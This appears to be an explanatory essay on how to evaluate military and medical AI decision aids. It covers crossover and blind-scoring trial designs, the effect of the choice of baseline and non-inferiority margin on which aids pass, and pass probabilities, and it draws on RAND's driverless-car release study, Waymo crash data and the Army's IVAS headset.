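When the same crews work both with and without the aid, evaluators have to separate the aid's effect from the effect of practice. Suppose the aid adds five points and having already done one session adds four. If every crew works unaided first, they will score nine points higher with the aid. If half the crews start with the aid instead, those crews will score only one point higher with it, because practice helps their unaided session. Averaging the two halves' gains of nine and one gives five, the aid's true effect.

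Evaluators can balance two scenarios at the same time, in case one is harder:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenario A without the aid | Scenario B with the aid |
| 2 | Scenario A with the aid | Scenario B without the aid |
| 3 | Scenario B without the aid | Scenario A with the aid |
| 4 | Scenario B with the aid | Scenario A without the aid |

With equal numbers of crews randomly assigned to the groups, each scenario appears equally often in each arm and in each session. The comparison is fair only if practice helps crews about as much whichever arm they do first. If the aid teaches crews a method that they keep using without it, groups 2 and 4 will do unusually well in their unaided session, and the trial will understate the aid's benefit. Using separate crews for each arm avoids this problem but requires more people.

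Testing people first alone and then with an AI can make the AI look more helpful than it is. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then reassessed the same cases on the same day with an AI's suggestions. This order suits an aid that gives a second opinion, but some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look without the AI, and those corrections would count as the AI's effect. A group that reassessed the cases without suggestions would show how often this happens.

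### Scorers who don't know which arm they are scoring

A crew knows whether it has an AI aid, but the people who score its answers often don't need to. Blind scoring matters little when crews identify vehicles on a range, because evaluators already know what each vehicle is. It matters much more for battle plans, because scorers have to judge whether an untried plan would work. A scorer who is enthusiastic about AI may overlook a small flaw in a machine's plan, and a sceptical scorer may look harder for one.

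Evaluators can put every plan into the same format, remove names and times, and mix the plans before giving them to scorers. Evaluators should write down what counts as a viable plan beforehand and have two people score each plan separately. Scorers might still recognise a machine's style, so evaluators can ask them to guess where each plan came from. If scorers can't tell, they should be right only about as often as chance predicts.

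In MASH, by contrast, the operators also served as expert evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them to receive comments. That arrangement works well for improving software, but people who have spent two weeks shaping a tool are poorly placed to score it impartially at the end. A service could keep the arrangement for development, then use new crews and blind scorers for the pass/fail test.

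### Is a stressed, average crew the realistic baseline?

Ohlund defended the time pressure in DASH-3 as realistic because operators would have to make decisions under it in war. He also gave them problems outside their usual training because future operations will cross several domains. On this view, a trial that compares an aid with rested experts sets an unfair standard, since most units don't have a team of them. If the choice in combat is between a tired junior planner with the aid and the same planner without it, evaluators should compare those two.

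The argument also applies to medicine. Сизов reports that Dominic King, a Microsoft health executive, told TechCrunch that demand for medical expertise was growing faster than supply. Where patients can't see a specialist in time, a general physician is a fair baseline even for a rare disease.

This is a good reason to include stress and ordinary operators, but it doesn't justify every handicap in DASH-3. Planners will face deadlines and unfamiliar problems in war, but they won't have to replace their normal data with unclassified substitutes, as the test's security rules required. Evaluators should keep the difficulties planners would face in war and remove those that come only from the test, or at least measure how much these lower scores.

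The aided crew also has to work under stress. The person who checks the software's plans gets tired and may approve a bad one to meet a deadline. Scoring the algorithm alone misses this risk, no matter how realistic the conditions were for the human planners.

A service should also ask whether it could improve the average crew more cheaply. Suppose unaided planners get 48% of their decisions right on unfamiliar problems, and two weeks of training raises that to 75%. Similarly trained planners with the aid reach 85%. The aid adds ten points for a service willing to provide the training. Comparing trained, aided planners with untrained, unaided ones would show a gain of 37 points and credit the aid with 27 that came from the training.

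## Which AI aids each rule would field

Two fair trials can lead to opposite decisions about the same aid because their planners chose different rules. In the invented example below, unaided operators identify 80% of vehicles correctly, crews with the legacy system identify 84%, and non-inferiority tests use a margin of three percentage points.

| Aid (invented) | Algorithm alone | Aided crew | Other benefit |
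|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 87% | None |
| B | 70% | 83% | None |
| C | 76% | 79% | Halves decision time |
| D | 86% | 88% | None |
| E | 65% | 74% | None |

If evaluators knew these true scores exactly, six possible rules would give these results:

| Rule | Score the aided crew needs | Aids that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Better than unaided operators | Above 80% | A, B, D |
| Better than the legacy system | Above 84% | A, D |
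| Better than the algorithm alone | Above the algorithm's score | B, C, D, E |
| Better than both unaided operators and the algorithm alone | Above 80% and above the algorithm's score | B, D |
| No worse than unaided operators | Above 77% | A, B, C, D |
| No worse than the legacy system | Above 81% | A, B, D |

D passes every rule, so the choice of rule matters only for the other four aids.

Crews using E score nine points higher than E's algorithm does on its own but six points lower than operators with no aid. A service that compared crews only with the algorithm would issue E, and a unit that replaced its legacy system with E would lose ten points. Beating the algorithm is therefore unsafe as the only pass criterion.

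Requiring complementarity, so that crews must also beat unaided operators, excludes E. It also excludes A, even though A's crews identify four more vehicles in every hundred than B's, which pass. Excluding A makes sense if the service may run A's algorithm without a crew, because the algorithm alone would score 92%. If a soldier must confirm every target, the service would give up A's 87% and either keep the 84% it already has or buy B and get 83%.

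C passes only two of the rules: non-inferiority to unaided operators and the comparison with the algorithm alone, which E also passes. In a unit that works unaided today, C lowers accuracy by one point and halves decision time. In a unit with the legacy system, it lowers accuracy by five points. Suppose a crew with the legacy system checks 50 vehicles in an hour and gets 42 right and eight wrong. In the same hour, a crew with C could check 100, getting 79 right and 21 wrong. An intelligence unit with a backlog of drone video might welcome that trade, but a gunner might fire at some of the 13 additional vehicles the crew gets wrong.

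B passes the non-inferiority test against the legacy system, but its crews are one point worse and gain nothing else, so a unit with the legacy system has no reason to want it.

In four of the six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, aided clinicians beat unaided ones clearly enough to pass a superiority test but still did worse than the AI alone. These real workflows resemble A, and the coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite is closer to B.

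### The chance of passing a real trial

Evaluators never know the true scores, so a good aid can fail by bad luck. Rearranging the earlier sample-size formula gives the chance of a pass:

chance of passing = Φ((*d* − *L*) ÷ *s* − 1.96)

As before, *d* is the true difference from the baseline and *L* is the threshold the aid has to clear (0 for superiority, −0.03 for a 3-point margin). The standard error is *s*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below *x*.

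For A against the legacy system, with 900 independent decisions in each arm, *s* is √((0.87 × 0.13 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 900), or about 0.0166. With a true gain of three points, 0.03 ÷ 0.0166 − 1.96 = −0.15, so A has a 44% chance of passing a superiority test. The non-inferiority test adds the 3-point margin to the gain, so 0.06 ÷ 0.0166 − 1.96 = 1.66, and A has a 95% chance of passing.

The same calculation for the other aids and rules gives these approximate chances, if evaluators also score each algorithm on 900 separate scenes:

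| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than unaided operators | 98% | 37% | Under 1% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Better than the legacy system | 44% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 69% | Under 1% |
| Better than the algorithm alone | Under 1% | Over 99% | 33% | 24% | 99% |
| Better than both unaided operators and the algorithm alone | Under 1% | 37% | Under 1% | 24% | Under 1% |
| No worse than unaided operators | Over 99% | 91% | 18% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
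| No worse than the legacy system | 95% | 21% | Under 1% | 99% | Under 1% |

Under the algorithm-alone rule, E, the worst aid, almost always passes, and D, the best, usually fails. E's crews beat their algorithm by nine points, but D's beat theirs by only two, which often can't be distinguished from zero with 900 decisions. Scoring the algorithms on many thousands of scenes would raise D's chance of passing only a little, to about 45%.

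Aid C qualifies under the rule of being no worse than unaided operators, but it would pass only about one trial in five because its true score is two points above the threshold. The service would need about 6,400 decisions per arm to give it an 80% chance of passing, so a small trial could leave a commander who wants a faster aid without one.

In a trial of this size, an aid must also exceed the rule's threshold to be likely to pass. Crews with a new aid would need a true score of about 88.5%, 4.5 points above the legacy system, to have an 80% chance of showing superiority. They would need to be nearly two points better than the legacy system to have the same chance of passing even the non-inferiority test.

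These figures assume independent decisions. If each crew makes 50 decisions and results within a crew are as correlated as in the earlier example (*r* = 0.05), 900 decisions provide only as much information as about 260 independent ones. A's chance of passing against the legacy system then falls to about 16% for superiority and 50% for non-inferiority.

### What each rule encourages developers to build

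A developer who knows the rule can design for it, and the algorithm-alone baseline is the easiest to exploit because the developer also supplies the baseline. Suppose crews using A keep 92% of its right labels and correct 30% of its wrong ones. A's algorithm is right 92% of the time, so the crews score 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.30, or 87%, and fail because the algorithm alone does better. If the developer substitutes an algorithm that is right 75% of the time and the crews behave the same way, they score 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 76.5%. The aid now passes, although the crews score more than ten points lower than they did with A and would do better with no aid.

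Crews would probably overrule a weak algorithm more often, so the real loss might be smaller. The developer could submit a weak algorithm without sabotaging anything, either by using last year's version or by deciding not to pay for an improvement that would make the trial harder to pass.

Requiring crews to beat unaided operators as well would stop the 75% version, because crews using it score 76.5% and unaided operators score 80%. But a company that had developed both A and B would still have an incentive to submit B. A company can also pass honestly by helping crews notice wrong labels, for instance by marking the ones the algorithm is unsure of. A service can encourage that work without the perverse incentive by judging the aid on the crew's score and reporting the algorithm's score alongside it.

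If the baseline is the unaided operator or the legacy system, a developer gains nothing from a worse algorithm unless it somehow makes crews more accurate. Better labels, a clearer screen and better training all help. The two baselines still lead to different products, because a developer can stop at B's 83% if it has to beat only unaided operators, but not if it has to beat the legacy system.

Non-inferiority tests encourage developers to work on speed, weight, cost or staffing, but a developer may also choose worse performance because the margin allows it. If crews would score 84% with an expensive processor and 82% with a cheap one, a 3-point margin against the legacy system gives the company reason to fit the cheap one. Defence contracts already contain allowances of this kind. The Pentagon paid incentive fees for on-time delivery of the F-35 fighter, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*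 (2026) reports that the contractor could deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn some of the fee.

The size of the trial also affects when developers submit improvements. If an aid needs a true gain of 4.5 points for a good chance of passing, a company with a 2-point improvement may hold it back to combine with later ones. Units would then wait longer for small but real improvements.

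### The cost of a bad aid and the cost of waiting

Suppose a force identifies 2,000 vehicles a month with the legacy system. It would make 60 fewer mistakes a month if it switched to A and 200 more if it switched to E. The force has an aid that might perform like either one, and it could test the aid for another six months.

If the aid is like A, the wait costs 360 mistakes that the crews could have avoided. If it is like E, and the service would otherwise have taken a year to notice the problem and withdraw it, the wait prevents 2,400. Waiting reduces the expected number of mistakes if

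*p* × (monthly loss × months until withdrawal) > (1 − *p*) × (monthly gain × months of waiting)

where *p* is the chance that the aid is bad. With these figures, the service should wait if *p* is more than about 13%. If it could detect and withdraw a bad aid within three months, the wait would prevent only 600 mistakes, and *p* would have to be above about 38%. A service that monitors its aids closely and keeps its old equipment ready can therefore afford to field new ones on weaker evidence.

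The calculation assumes that six more months of testing would always tell A from E, and it counts every mistake equally. Some mistakes, such as an attack on a civilian truck, can't be undone by withdrawing the aid. But crews with the legacy system also make such mistakes, and a service that rejects a better aid is responsible for some of them. An inquiry is less likely to trace those mistakes to the decision to reject the aid.

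GAO describes both problems in American weapons programmes. It warns that every month of delay leaves troops with older, less capable equipment. Delays to the KC-46 tanker aircraft, for example, have forced the Pentagon to spend billions to keep its old KC-135s flying. But the warning applies only if the new equipment is better, and GAO estimates that the Army spent $1.8 billion on the IVAS headset without getting a usable capability.

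Relaxing a pass criterion would do little to reduce most of that delay. Major programmes now take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability, and GAO blames weak planning and slow, linear development. A six-month trial adds little to that, but it matters much more for recognition software, since a developer might release two new versions in six months. GAO recommends the approach of leading commercial companies, which review each product at least every six months and hold back most of the funding until they have validated a design.

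### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

Researchers have studied the drawbacks of a strict rule most thoroughly for driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. All three policies are superiority rules with a minimum gain, and the baseline is the driver the car replaces.

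RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article by the research organisation where both worked, gives two of the 500 scenarios that they modelled:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
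| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late cars are much safer when they arrive, and buyers adopt them faster, but they save 520,000 fewer lives than the early cars. The early cars start saving lives sooner, and they reach the higher standard of about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late cars go on sale.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that releasing autonomous vehicles early could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and was better in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, early release could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths and was better in every condition the researchers explored.

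The result depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve mainly through miles driven on public roads, so delaying their release also delays their improvement. Waiting would cause few extra deaths if developers could make the cars much safer without widespread use, but Kalra and Groves considered such improvement implausible. Their results also depend on how fast people buy the cars, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars get safer. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), which documents the model, they argue that considering only safety on the day of release misses these later effects.

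Kalra told RAND that the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies, rather than selling the cars as soon as they were barely better than people. She said a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. RAND also disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the work.

### What road data have shown since

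Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes the largest relevant record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

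Both figures are well above RAND's 10% and 75% standards. The cars exceed the 90% standard on serious injuries but fall short of it on injuries of any kind. The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be as low as about 85% even if chance is the only source of error, so Waymo could not yet pass a test that required proof of 90%.

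RAND's model counted deaths, and there is even less data on those. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about 30 years, writes in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company has enough data for a credible conclusion about fatality rates.

Waymo estimates the human baseline from police reports of crashes on similar types of road, excluding freeways, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Adding unreported crashes would raise the human rate, but Waymo doesn't do this for serious injuries. Koopman, however, argues that it is unfair to compare a new car full of safety features with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of this seems likely to account for the whole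 82% gap, but the figures don't show how the cars would perform on a rural road in snow.

Waymo ran its own cars as taxis in a few cities and expanded over time, which was neither of RAND's two paths. It reached these crash rates while driving a tiny share of the country's miles. This weakens the assumption that large improvements need widespread release, but doesn't refute it, because Waymo's totals don't show how safe the cars were when the service began or how much carrying the public improved them.

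A military service could take a similar middle course by issuing A to a few units once it passes the non-inferiority test, keeping comparable units on the legacy system, and continuing to record both groups' decisions. With about 2,200 decisions per group, a superiority test would have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gain. The service should run that test only once, at the end, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false pass.

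RAND's numbers don't apply to recognition aids. A driverless car replaces the driver, so the study did not need to account for a crew that misuses good advice. Recognition software can also learn from recorded footage without a crew relying on its answers, so delaying its release would do less harm. The case for early release is stronger if the useful footage comes only from units in combat and someone can later establish what each vehicle was.

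### When a good average hides a dangerous pattern

On 9 November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over illegal passing of stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had already issued a software recall in 2025, and the regulator is questioning whether that recall worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). A car can pass school buses illegally many times without hitting a child, so the fault may not affect the crash rate.

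Koopman gives an extreme hypothetical case in which driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would accept this result, despite the lower total.

He therefore treats "no worse than human drivers" as one of several minimum conditions. The others include no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and no unjustified breaking of road rules. A car has to meet all of them, so a very good crash rate can't make up for failing another condition. Once it does, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. On that point he agrees with RAND's permissive policy.

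A recognition aid could have the same kind of fault. Crews with A make 13 mistakes per hundred vehicles. If most of those mistakes involved calling an ambulance hostile, A would still pass the same four rules. A separate margin for civilian vehicles called hostile could catch this.

### A fielding decision that turned on the baseline

No armed force appears to have published a case in which the choice of baseline determined whether it fielded an AI aid. The closest documented case is the Army's IVAS headset, which is mainly an augmented-reality display and which the Army intended to give to more than 100,000 soldiers. In the 2022 demonstration, a company did better with its current equipment than with the headset. DOT&E reported that the Army was changing its fielding plans because of the results and would put a redesigned version, 1.2, into full production instead of 1.0.

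The headset would probably have passed if the baseline had been a soldier with no night-vision device, who would be much easier to beat in the dark. That pass would have meant little, because the soldiers already had night-vision goggles.

The baseline had less influence on what followed. According to Army Times, GAO found that the programme never ran an operational test of version 1.1. The Army had scheduled an operational assessment of version 1.2 in April 2025 to inform its production decision. It cancelled the assessment and ended all testing, production and fielding of the headset, according to DOT&E. The high cost of version 1.2 would have counted against it even if soldiers had fought better with it.

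The defence company Anduril is developing a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, and plans continuous assessments in which brigades give their views on the latest version. Those views should improve the design, but to learn whether soldiers fight better with it than with their current goggles, the Army will also need to test units with the current goggles on the same missions.
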